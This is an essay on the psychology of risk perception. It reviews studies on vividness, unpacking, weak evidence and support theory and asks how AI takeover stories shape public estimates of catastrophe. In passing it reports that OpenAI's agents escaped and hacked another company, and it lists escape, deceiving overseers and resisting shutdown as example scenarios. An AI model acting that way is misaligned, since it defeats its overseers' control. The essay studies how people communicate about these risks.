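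Carroll's election experiment is better evidence about how people judge the whole danger. His students imagined a candidate winning and then judged the chance of that candidate winning in any way, much as a reader might finish a story about AI and then judge the chance of any AI catastrophe. But a win by one of two major candidates was already quite likely and easy to believe. Imagining an outcome that people consider absurd might have a different effect.

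### When the picture is hard to form

Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine having a disease and then to judge how likely they were to catch it. Imagining the symptoms raised the judged likelihood when they were easy to picture and lowered it when they were hard to picture. Most people can easily imagine a headache, for example, but not what an inflamed liver would feel like.

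Availability predicts this reversal if people treat difficulty imagining an event as evidence that it is unlikely. Someone who struggles to picture an illness may conclude that they are unlikely to get it. Tversky and Kahneman had similarly suggested that people would consider a one-off event very unlikely or impossible if no reasonable scenario came to mind.

An AI takeover seems to have features of both kinds of disease, although this is an inference from research on illness, not AI. Some parts are easy to picture because most people have seen films about rebellious machines, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 gave them a real example. Power cuts and epidemics are familiar too.

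Other parts are much harder to imagine, such as a program outthinking every government at once or using a technology that nobody has invented. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* makes the related point that people can often imagine a climate future more easily when it follows a familiar sequence of events than when it is unprecedented.

If the disease result carries over, the wording of a warning could determine whether it makes the danger seem more or less likely. "It will defeat us by means we can't foresee" might make a takeover seem less likely, because readers have to imagine it without any details. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are more confident about the outcome than about how it would happen. Their story about Sable does give readers something to picture, but if readers can picture a scene only because they have watched it in a film, it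 may also strike them as fiction.

Reading a story also differs from the task in these experiments, where participants had to produce the images themselves and some found that hard. A novelist or film-maker supplies most of the imagery, so a well-told story might make even a strange event easy to imagine.

### How large is the effect of vividness?

Researchers have compared the persuasive effects of vivid and plain messages in experiments for decades. In 1982 Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged the effect of vividness to be "weak if existent at all". They attributed the mixed results partly to researchers counting many different things as vivid, from photographs to personal stories.

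Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found a modest effect. Vivid messages moved attitudes in the intended direction by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.39. The effect on attitudes means that a random person who saw the vivid message would be more persuaded than a random person who saw the plain one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Without the studies that had extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

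Even these smaller figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without enough detail to calculate its size, and those studies are the most likely to have found little or no effect. Their test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, fell just short of statistical significance. They concluded that such bias was unlikely, but the results of the smaller studies were lopsided in the way it would produce.

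Results also varied widely around the average, and in some experiments vividness made the message less persuasive. In one, people who heard an editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. The researchers thought the vivid details had distracted listeners from the argument. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* proposes more generally that vividness helps when the thoughts it brings to mind are favourable to the message and hurts when they are not. For example, a story about killer software could persuade a reader who thinks of recent hacking incidents but put off one who thinks of bad science fiction.

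Blondé and Girandola found some support for this explanation. Vividness changed attitudes more in studies where people had more positive thoughts about the message, and more when the topic was positive than when it was negative, so it may help a warning less than an advertisement. The effect was also larger in studies where people remembered more of the message, as we would expect from availability, but only eight experiments on attitudes had measured memory.

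The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, so they don't directly show whether vividness changes how likely people think a danger is. A person can resolve to stop smoking after seeing a photograph of a diseased lung without changing their estimate of how many smokers get cancer. The experiments were also done mostly with students, and nearly all of them concerned health or purchases.

*From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing* (Ceylan, Diehl and Wood, 2023) is a newer and larger synthesis on a narrower subject. It combined 237 results from 40,705 people who had imagined consuming something in a positive way, much like the homeowners who imagined cable television. Here too the effect was small, with imagining slightly increasing positive behavioural responses. The same may not hold for imagining a catastrophe, because people who picture something pleasant have a reason to go and get it.

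People may also overestimate how persuasive vividness is. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which participants judged vivid messages more persuasive than plain ones, although the vivid messages had not changed their attitudes any more. A campaigner who finds a disaster story gripping, or a critic who fears it will cause panic, could easily overestimate its effect on the public.

### Pairing a story with the facts

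In most of these studies the researchers wanted to know whether imagery pushes people's judgments up. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Alyssa Sinclair, Shabnam Hakimi and colleagues at Duke University instead tried to make people's sense of risk more accurate. Bates, in *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, describes their experiment with 735 Americans in four groups:

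- One group imagined giving a dinner party for friends and relatives, whom they named. A guest coughed at the table and tested positive three days later, so the host had to call everyone.
- Another imagined the same thing happening to a stranger.
- A third read about a family of rabbits that fell ill after eating spoiled vegetables.
- The last group had no story.

Everyone then guessed the chance of meeting at least one infected person in local gatherings of 5 to 500 people. The researchers told them whether they had guessed too high or too low, based on current figures for their county. People who had underestimated the risk became more wary of everyday activities such as eating in a restaurant, though not of grocery shopping. People who had overestimated it became more relaxed about 12 of the 15 activities.

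So picturing a bad outcome does not have to leave people more afraid. The local figures probably accounted for most of the correction, since people could see from them which way they had been wrong. The personal story seems to have made the correction last, because the group that had imagined their own friends and relatives still showed the most change one to three weeks later. In a companion study of older adults, the personal story worked better than the numbers alone.

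The method depends on having a reliable figure to give people. County health departments could count infections, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

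## When can one scenario make the whole danger seem less likely?

People who struggle to imagine a disease tend to think they are less likely to catch it. But even a scenario that is easy to imagine can make a danger seem less likely. It may draw attention away from more likely ways for the danger to occur, or be so weak that people assume there are no better examples.

### When an example replaces better ones

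In a 1999 experiment, students judged "death from a natural cause" more probable than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although both descriptions cover the same deaths (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001, *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*). Psychologists call the shorter description packed, because it names only a category, and the longer one unpacked, because it also names examples. "Some other natural cause" is the residual category, which covers every natural cause the description doesn't name.

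The result contradicted support theory, an influential account of probability judgment that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. According to the theory, an example can raise the judged probability of a category by reminding people of something they had overlooked, but it should never lower that probability.

In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that naming typical examples of a category left people's probability judgments unchanged, while naming atypical ones lowered them. They compared, for instance, the probability that a businessman does business with "a European country" and with "England, France, or some other European country". *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, describes another case from the same research,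 in which death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" seemed less likely than death from "a disease". Diabetes is a common cause of death, but people may not think of it as one. In the 1978 study of lethal events, students' average estimate of deaths from diabetes was about a twentieth of the real number.

In a 2001 experiment, Hadjichristidis and colleagues separated the effect of naming an example in the question from the effect of merely bringing it to mind. They gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely Sarah was to hate "some types of pets". Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Two more groups answered the question about "some types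 of pets" after spending a minute memorising a word list that included either "tarantulas" or "horses".

| What the students saw | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Category only | 56.2 |
| Typical example in the question (tarantulas) | 57.3 |
| Atypical example in the question (horses) | 44.6 |
| Typical example on the word list | 55.1 |
| Atypical example on the word list | 55.0 |

Only the atypical example in the question clearly changed the average, lowering it by almost 12 points. The averages cover just seven questions, so it is hard to know how well they represent other topics.

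According to the researchers' explanation, called narrow interpretation, people who read "some types of pets" think of only a few that a child might well hate, such as tarantulas. If the question names horses, they think about horses instead. A girl who loves stuffed animals probably doesn't hate horses, so the statement seems less likely. The phrase "or some other types of pets" still covers tarantulas, but people give that phrase little thought. Naming tarantulas doesn't change how likely the statement seems, because people would have thought of them anyway.

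An unusual example doesn't always lower the judged probability. Sloman and colleagues distinguished how typical an example is from how much support it offers, meaning how strongly it suggests that the event will happen. An atypical example that offers more support than the ones it replaces should raise the judged probability, and they found that it did. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014, *Unpacking estimates of task duration*) found a similar pattern in three studies that asked people how long a complex task would take. Naming parts of the task could raise, lower or leave unchanged the estimates, and naming atypical parts that took a long time raised them.

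### Do people just misread the question?

Perhaps people who read "horses or some other types of pets" assume the question is about animals like horses, and so give a sensible answer to a different question. To prevent this misreading, the 2001 experiment spelled out the alternative: Sarah hates some types of pets "as opposed to loving all pets".

In *Diversity Effects*, Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested directly for misreading. They told 102 Italians about predictions Paolo had made about Maria, for example that she went on vacation to "Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country". Participants then said whether various facts, such as a trip to Spain, supported each prediction. Those who saw similar examples, like these, made no mistakes on an average of 9.6 of the 12 predictions, compared with 10.6 for those who saw more varied examples. Some participants therefore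 misread the predictions, but this did not explain why varied examples led to higher probability judgments in the same research.

Misreading was clearest for three vague categories, including a present for a mother. "AI catastrophe" is also vague, so a person who hears about an escaping system "or some other AI catastrophe" may not realise that a war caused by a faulty warning system would count.

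Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, avoided vague categories by grouping objects by the first letter of their names. Participants imagined a friend looking at a scene that they couldn't see themselves. The friend mentioned one object, such as a pillow, and participants judged how likely the scene was to contain, for example, an object whose name started with A. Some questions gave examples typical of a scene with a pillow (an armchair, an alarm clock, an apple), and others gave atypical ones (an arch, an airplane, artichokes).

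Atypical examples lowered the judged probability in all four of their experiments, which involved 370 people in total. The second experiment showed that whether an example is typical depends on context. "Bedspread" goes with a pillow but not with a faucet, and it lowered the estimate only when the friend had mentioned a faucet. Likewise, whether an escaping AI system seems an obvious danger or a strange one might depend on whether someone has just read about OpenAI's escaped agents.

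Typical examples raised the estimates in three of the four experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues. Sloman and colleagues had generally found no such increase, with one exception. When they asked about guns sold in hardware stores, mentioning a staple gun raised the estimates, presumably because people hadn't counted staple guns as guns. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their time limit explains the difference. People had 20 seconds to answer in the first experiment, and in a hurry they might miss even obvious objects unless the question named them.

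They also explain the effect of atypical examples differently. In their model, the mind moves from one possibility to another, staying longer on likely ones. A person who starts with an airplane in a bedroom quickly abandons it and may move on to a lamp, which doesn't start with A and so counts against the category. If the model is right, the effect should weaken when people have more time and attention. The evidence is mixed. Making people remember digits at the same time increased the drop caused by atypical examples, but people who answered quickly did not show a significantly larger drop than those who answered slowly.

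The model also covers a related finding by Paul Windschitl and John Chambers that people think an outcome is more likely after seeing implausible alternatives to it. If this applies to warnings, a far-fetched disaster story could make people more confident that nothing will go wrong.

### An invented example with AI

The following numbers are made up to illustrate narrow interpretation. Ana can think of three ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. She gives a 4% chance to an engineered virus, 3% to an accidental war and 2% to an attack on power grids. For simplicity, assume that no two of these can happen together. When someone asks her how likely an AI catastrophe is, she says 9%.

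Ana thinks there is a 9% chance that AI causes a catastrophe in one of three ways. She has never considered a fourth, that an AI system might escape and seize power, but she would give it a 1% chance if she did. She is then asked, "How likely is it that an AI system escapes and seizes power, or that AI causes a catastrophe in some other way?" If she added the escape to the other three dangers, she would say 10%. But if she thinks mainly about the escape and gives the other three only a third of their proper weight, she says 1% + 3% = 4%. She has learned of a new danger and been given no reason to doubt the old ones, yet her answer is less than half what it would have been.

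Ben agrees with Ana about the other three dangers but gives the escape an 8% chance. If he neglects the others to the same extent, he answers 11% (8% + 3%). That is higher than the 9% he would have given without the example, but still lower than the 17% his beliefs add up to. In this illustration, the example lowers the answer of anyone who gives the escape less than a 6% chance and raises the answer of anyone who gives it more.

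People who have seen a lot of films about rebellious machines may already think of the escape first when they think of AI dangers, in which case naming it should make little difference. The Quinnipiac poll suggests that many people are like Ana, since more Americans worried about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own. But the danger that worries people most isn't necessarily the one they think of first.

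The experiments also differ from a typical AI warning because the examples that lowered people's estimates were part of the question, whereas a newspaper reader may judge the danger long after reading the story. Memorising the word "horses" beforehand had no effect on judgments about Sarah. A whole book about an escaping system is a much stronger reminder than one word on a list, so it might have an effect, but we can't tell from the pet experiment.

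### When more detail makes an event seem less likely

Naming examples of a danger can make it seem less likely, even when the examples are obvious. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that spelling out an event often had this effect, especially when people already had the details firmly in mind. They concluded that extra detail makes an event feel less simple, which people take as a sign that it is unlikely.

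For instance, everyone knows which days make up the weekend, so "her birthday falls on a Saturday or a Sunday" adds no information to "her birthday falls on a weekend", but it takes slightly more work to read. According to Redden and Frederick, that extra work could make the longer sentence seem less probable.

People may be misapplying the rule that a story becomes less likely with each added step. The rule doesn't apply to extra routes to the same danger, but a reader who notices only that a warning is complicated may treat routes like steps.

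This seems to clash with the forecasting experiment from 1982, in which analysts rated a break in US–Soviet relations as more likely when it was paired with an invasion of Poland. But the invasion supplied a cause that many analysts may not have considered. Detail probably makes an event seem more likely when it explains how the event could happen, and less likely when it repeats what people already know. If so, the steps of an escape story could persuade a newcomer while making the danger seem less likely to someone who has heard the story many times.

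Splitting a number into parts can have a similar effect. Medical Xpress (2022) illustrates research by Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor with a gene that can cause Alzheimer's disease. People may worry when they hear that 27% of the population has one or more copies. The risk feels less urgent if they also learn that 25% have one copy and 2% have two, although the total is still 27%. UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers* explains that this kind of detail also made people think they were less likely to *win* something, so the effect does not come only from wanting reassurance about a frightening disease.

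One possible reason is that a small number like 2% makes people think "unlikely". Another is that some people average the two numbers when they should add them. Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2001) considered averaging as an explanation for their results. They cited an experiment about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious woman, in which people found "Linda is a journalist" more convincing than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". The longer statement can't be less likely, because it is true whenever the shorter one is.

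A warning that puts the risk of AI catastrophe at "10%, of which 8% comes from misuse and 2% from escape" might therefore alarm people less than a plain "10%". That would be a problem for anyone who lists several routes to disaster with a probability for each.

### When one memory crowds out others

Economists have recently built models of belief in which memories compete with each other. *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2023) applies such a model to new dangers, for which people have few relevant experiences. In this model, people estimating a danger sometimes recall a statistic from the news. Otherwise they recall experiences and use them to imagine the event happening. The easier the event is to imagine, the more likely they judge it to be.

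People are more likely to recall experiences that resemble the event. In the model, the chance of recalling an experience is its similarity to the event divided by the total similarity of all the experiences in memory. These chances add up to 100%, so making one experience easier to recall makes the others harder to recall. Each experience therefore raises the estimate by helping people imagine the danger, but it can also lower the estimate by making it harder to recall other experiences that might have been more convincing.

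A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a person has ten experiences that are equally easy to recall when thinking about some danger. Two of them make the danger seem real half the time, and the other eight never do. On average, a recalled experience makes the danger seem real 10% of the time. The person then watches ten films about the danger, which are just as easy to recall but so implausible that each makes the danger seem real only 4% of the time. The average over all twenty experiences is 7%. Every film made the danger slightly easier to imagine, but the films lowered the average because they were less convincing than the person's earlier experiences were on average.

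Bordalo and colleagues began with surveys of 4,525 Americans during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. People who had been in hospital in the previous year for something other than COVID-19 estimated the death rate among infected people at 11.8% on average, while everyone else estimated it at 7.9%. This fits the idea that people use their experience of one illness to imagine another.

A difference between age groups fits the idea of interference. Respondents aged 18 to 30 gave themselves an average 8% chance of dying if they caught the virus, while those over 69 gave themselves 3.6%. The real risks were about 0.01% and 4.7%. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people found it harder to imagine dying of COVID-19 because they had so many other experiences to recall, including hardships they had survived. But young and old people differ in many other ways, and surviving hardships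 might simply make someone more optimistic.

The team found stronger evidence when they prompted some people to recall particular experiences before judging the risk of a serious cyberattack. Experiences that resembled a cyberattack more closely raised the estimates more. Prompting people to recall one experience also made their other experiences less useful for predicting their answers. This supports the idea that recalling one memory crowds out others, but it doesn't show that a story about a danger lowers the overall estimate.

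When people think about AI catastrophe, they are likely to recall a well-known escape story, because it is about AI and many people have heard it often. It might keep them from recalling a long power cut or the first weeks of the pandemic, which don't involve AI but could help them imagine society breaking down. Under the model, the story would raise the estimates of people who find it more convincing than those memories and could lower the estimates of people who don't.

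### When a weak reason is worse than none

In 2011 Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported that a weak reason to believe something can make people believe it less, which they called the weak evidence effect. In an example described by Brown University (2011), where they worked, participants judged how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would make up at least a fifth of American cars by 2025. Some of them first read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buyers. They gave *lower* estimates than people who read nothing about the bill, even though another group, shown the sentence about the bill separately, rated it as evidence in favour.

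New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes another question from the research, about whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010. The weak evidence was that the *Denver Post* had endorsed one Republican in a close Colorado race.

The effect persisted when money was at stake. In two of the five experiments, people chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if a prediction came true. The bet is worth more on average if the prediction has more than a one-in-three chance of coming true. One prediction was that milk in a refrigerator would spoil by a certain date. People were less willing to bet on it if they had read that the power had been out for 30 minutes, even though an outage can only make milk spoil sooner.

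Sloman explained that people consider whether the named cause would produce the result and neglect other causes. A $250 credit obviously won't put millions of people in new cars. People who hear nothing about the credit think of better reasons, perhaps fuel prices or improving batteries. "People take what you suggest and run with it," Fernbach said. This resembles narrow interpretation, except that people focus on a piece of evidence rather than an example of a category.

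Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found that under some conditions, the probabilities people gave to all the possible outcomes of a question added up to less than 100%, partly because they thought too little about the outcomes they weren't judging. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a low probability for this reason may not give a correspondingly high probability to AI turning out safe.

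The weak evidence effect may be limited to quick judgments. ABC News (2011) reports that participants had to decide quickly in all five experiments. Fernbach thought weak evidence probably affects slower decisions too, but he and Sloman said that jurors, scientists and investors often weigh several pieces of evidence.

### When the weak reason comes from a persuader

Another explanation is that people are reasoning sensibly. If a lawyer who wants a conviction calls only one unconvincing witness, the jury may reasonably conclude there are no better ones. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) argued in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* that weak evidence should backfire when people expect the speaker to use the strongest evidence available.

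One test of this used a game about five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge has to decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". Both contestants can see all the sticks, but each may show the judge only one.

Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If the contestant picked it at random, it is weak evidence for "longer", because the other four sticks should average 5 inches and all five should average 5.2. But a contestant who wants to win would show the longest stick, so none of the others would be longer than 6 inches. If every length is equally likely, those four should average only 3.5 inches and all five should average 4, which makes the 6-inch stick good evidence for "shorter".

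The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, and then played the judge. On a scale where 50 was neutral, the 485 who expected the strongest evidence averaged 34.7 after seeing a weak stick, so it pushed them away from the conclusion it was meant to support. The other 238 averaged 50.1, so it hardly moved them. Because the researchers did not assign these expectations at random, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game. Expecting the strongest evidence also probably doesn't explain every case, since people probably don't treat a power cut in a story about milk as somebody's best argument.

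Public warnings about AI come from people who want to persuade. If a famous researcher has a whole interview to explain how AI could kill everyone and tells an unconvincing story, listeners may conclude that there isn't a convincing one. In the Politico poll, about a quarter of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing, and those people seem especially likely to reason this way.

Telling people that a story is not the strongest case for the danger should help keep them from doubting the whole danger if they find the story weak. Yudkowsky and Soares's title, "One Extinction Scenario", gives readers a reason not to judge the whole danger by that story. *AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess, so a reader who finds it weak has better grounds to doubt the rest.

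### What should a rebuttal change?

Sloman suggested, based on his findings, that one can undermine an opponent by drawing attention to their weakest argument. A critic of AI warnings can go further and refute the weak argument completely. How much should that refutation change an audience's estimate of the danger?

Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance in total, including a 5% chance that it happens through an escape. They then learn for certain that no escape will happen. Catastrophes that don't involve an escape made up at least 15 of the 20 percentage points, and the news doesn't rule those out, so the new estimate shouldn't be below 15%. In general, learning only that one route won't occur never justifies lowering the total by more than that route's probability, whether or not the routes share causes.

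Ruling out one scenario should often lower the total risk by less than that scenario's own probability, because a catastrophe that begins with an escape might otherwise have happened some other way. For example, if there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, ruling one out lowers the total by about 4 points rather than 5.

For people who know only one scenario, a large fall in their estimate of the danger can be rational. If someone puts the danger at 20%, and the escape scenario accounts for 18 of those percentage points, refuting it should leave them at about 2%. If they made a mistake, it was neglecting the other routes beforehand. The more of the danger people attribute to one scenario, the more a good rebuttal of it should reassure them, which makes a debate that rests on a single scenario fragile.

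A rebuttal may also show more than that one route is closed. "Programs can't copy themselves onto other computers unnoticed" is an objection to one step in one story, but "AI systems will never pursue goals that their makers didn't intend" would, if true, rule out several routes at once. People also learn something about the speaker whose scenario is rebutted. For example, a listener might think an expert is equally likely to be careful or careless, and put the risk at 20% if the expert is careful and 2% if not, which averages 11%. If the expert then makes a serious mistake that one in five careful experts and three in five careless ones would make, the chance that this expert is careful drops to 25%, and the listener's estimate of the risk drops to 6.5%. That could happen even if the mistake concerned a route the listener had never believed in.

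The experiments on examples and weak evidence provide only indirect evidence about rebuttals. Researchers tested what happens when they add a poor example, but they never refuted a scenario and then asked how likely the whole danger was.

Research on how people reason about several causes is also of limited help. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* notes that psychologists have done very little work on negative evidence in such problems. It describes experiments in which people assumed that two causes contributed independently to one effect. When told that the effect was absent, participants tended, correctly, to consider one cause equally likely whatever they knew about the other. But they tended to do the same in cases where learning about one cause should have changed their view of the other. If people keep causes this separate, refuting one route to disaster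 might leave their belief in the rest intact. However, the experiments used abstract puzzles that didn't involve a frightening story or an expert whom participants might distrust.

A direct test would give one group only the escape story and another group the same story alongside other routes to the danger. The researchers would ask both groups to estimate the total risk, refute the escape story, and then ask again. They would also need to ask at the start how likely each person thought the escape was, because otherwise they couldn't tell an overreaction to the refutation from a reasonable response.

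Failed predictions and false alarms pose a similar problem, but in these cases events refute the claim. If the disaster in *AI 2027* doesn't arrive on schedule, readers can conclude that the danger was never real or that the story's timing was wrong. Gershman (2019) argues that it can be rational for people to keep a central belief after evidence against it, but only if they were already very confident in it and are willing to adopt extra assumptions that explain what went wrong. He acknowledges that the same habits of mind sometimes lead to preposterous beliefs.

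This example uses invented numbers to show how much confidence such a defence can preserve. Suppose a forecast of an early warning sign, such as a serious AI accident by a certain date, has a 30% chance of coming true if the danger is real and no chance if it isn't. When the forecast fails, someone who was 90% sure of the danger should still be 86% sure, and someone who gave it 20% should drop to 15%. After five independent failures, they should be at 60% and 4%. But if both had agreed that the forecast had a 90% chance of coming true if the danger was real, a single failure should take the believer from 90% to 47% and the sceptic from 20% to about 2%.

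## Does listing many routes raise the judged risk?

A good list of the ways a danger could come about often makes it seem more likely, though a poor example can make it seem less likely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky told people about a criminal trial. Some judged the probability that it would "not result in a guilty verdict", and others judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", meaning a jury that can't agree. The second group's median answer was higher, although both descriptions cover the same outcomes. Presumably many people in the first group had thought only of an acquittal.

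### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained results like this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If A is one hypothesis and B is its alternative, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

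where s stands for support. Support has no fixed unit, so only the ratio matters.

The theory's main claim is about what happens to support when someone names the parts of a hypothesis. For a danger that can come about by route 1 or route 2, but not by both at once,

s(danger) ≤ s(route 1 or route 2) ≤ s(route 1) + s(route 2)

The first term is the danger named on its own, the second is the same danger with its routes listed, and the third is the total when people consider each route separately. The 1994 version treated the second and third as equal. Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed that assumption in 1997, partly because people may lump similar items on a list back together.

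As an invented example, suppose a reader's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 1 and her support for "AI causes no catastrophe" is 9. She judges the chance of catastrophe to be 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. She then reads a warning that lists an engineered virus, an accidental war, an escaped system "or anything else", and her support for catastrophe rises to 1.5. She now judges the chance to be 1.5/(1.5 + 9), or about 14%.

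If someone asks her about the four items one at a time, she may find support of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for them. With support for the alternative still at 9, she gives them chances of 8.2%, 6.3%, 4.3% and 2.2%, which add up to about 21%. Her estimate of the danger is 10%, 14% or 21% depending on how someone asks, even though she has learned no new facts. Psychologists call it subadditivity when people judge a whole less likely than the sum of the chances they give to its parts.

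By the same formula, listing ways for things to go well lowers the judged risk. If a critic also lists some, such as a ban on dangerous research or oversight that works, her support for the alternative might rise from 9 to 12, which would lower her answer from 14% to 11%. A list of routes to disaster therefore raises the judged risk most when nobody lists routes to safety next to it.

Tversky and Koehler found more subadditivity when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. Nobody can express human extinction as a frequency, so judgments about it may be especially subadditive. Tversky and Koehler also found more subadditivity when the evidence was compatible with the hypotheses. For example, the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company might seem to support an escape, a cyberattack and a loss of human control, and so raise people's separate estimates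 of all three.

### Why a car won't start

The best-known evidence that people neglect whatever a list leaves out predates support theory. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches, as engineers do with the ways a system can fail. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures.

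Three groups of students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch of a diagram accounted for. One group saw the full diagram, which had six causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The other two groups saw diagrams that left out three of the six causes.

| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | First shortened diagram (29 students) | Second shortened diagram (26 students) |
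|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | not shown |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| *Correct share for "all other problems"* | *8%* | *47%* | *61%* |

The last row is the sum of what the first group gave to "all other problems" and to the missing causes. A student who noticed that the ignition system was missing should have counted ignition failures under "all other problems". Instead, students gave most of the missing causes' share to the causes that were still listed.

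The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Mechanics who saw the first shortened diagram gave "all other problems" 22%, when the correct share was 44%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to the right place, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same diagram. Still, people who repaired cars for a living overlooked more than half of the share that belonged to causes they dealt with regularly. (There were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other.)

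The students' answers may have been a reasonable response to the instructions, which described the causes on every diagram as "major deficiencies". A student who knew little about cars could assume that a diagram of major causes left out only minor ones. This explanation is less convincing for the mechanics, who already knew that ignition systems fail.

These percentages show how people divide up a fixed number of failures, so they can't show whether a longer list makes failure itself seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues report that, in a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram judged a car less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full one. This is close to comparing a warning that lists few routes with one that lists many, and it suggests that listing more routes raises the judged risk.

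The researchers also added detail to the whole diagram or to some of its branches, which had only small effects. But splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. Similarly, a writer who lists "AI deceives its overseers" and "AI resists shutdown" separately may lead readers to give more weight to loss of control, even though the two items largely describe the same worry.

### Doctors and search planners

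Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested support theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, whose job includes judging probabilities. The doctors read a short case about a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

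With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" a 50% chance on average. With the long list, they gave the three extra diseases and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities. Their estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Appendicitis is the textbook cause of pain in that spot, so the doctors almost certainly knew about it. They probably gave a disease less weight when it was included in "none of the above" than when it was listed separately.

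In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of just one outcome:

- dying in hospital (14% on average)
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26%)
- living for between one and ten years (55%)
- living for more than ten years (69%)

Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the chances should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. To test whether people overestimate whatever a researcher asks about, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half estimated his chance of surviving the hospital stay, and half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. When there are only two possibilities, naming one makes the other obvious, and the overestimate disappears.

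In other experiments, however, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the judged chances of two opposite outcomes added up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others (*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*). Support theory in its original form can't explain either result.

A list can also affect what people decide to do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache, and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it named sinusitis and four other conditions, 32% did. This is much like comparing a single risk scenario with a list of several, and the study measured support for action, which most of this research neglects. But the four added conditions, which included bleeding around the brain, were far more alarming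 than sinusitis. The students may have responded more to the seriousness of the examples than to their number.

Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied a decision in searches for people missing in the wilderness, where neglecting "somewhere else" can be fatal. Planners mark out a search area, divide it into segments and estimate the chance that the person is in each. They also estimate the chance that the person is in the "rest of the world", meaning anywhere outside the area. According to Hill, searchers most often fail to find someone in reasonable time because the person has left the search area and the planners are too slow to extend it.

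Hill showed a map to 32 men who had experience planning searches. In the imaginary case it accompanied, a 27-year-old deer hunter had vanished in a Canadian forest. The men first estimated the chances that he was inside and outside the search area. Half of them then estimated the chance that he was in each of five segments within the area. The other half considered five ways he could have left it, such as by following a trail north across a stream. Finally, everyone made both overall estimates again.

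Planners who considered the five ways out had originally put the chance that the hunter had left at 19%. The chances they gave to the five ways added up to 72% on average, but when they judged the overall chance again, they put it at only 22%. Among planners who considered the segments inside the area, the estimate went from 16% to 14%. The difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant, but each group had 16 people and no group skipped the listing, so the study doesn't show precisely how much either list changed the estimates.

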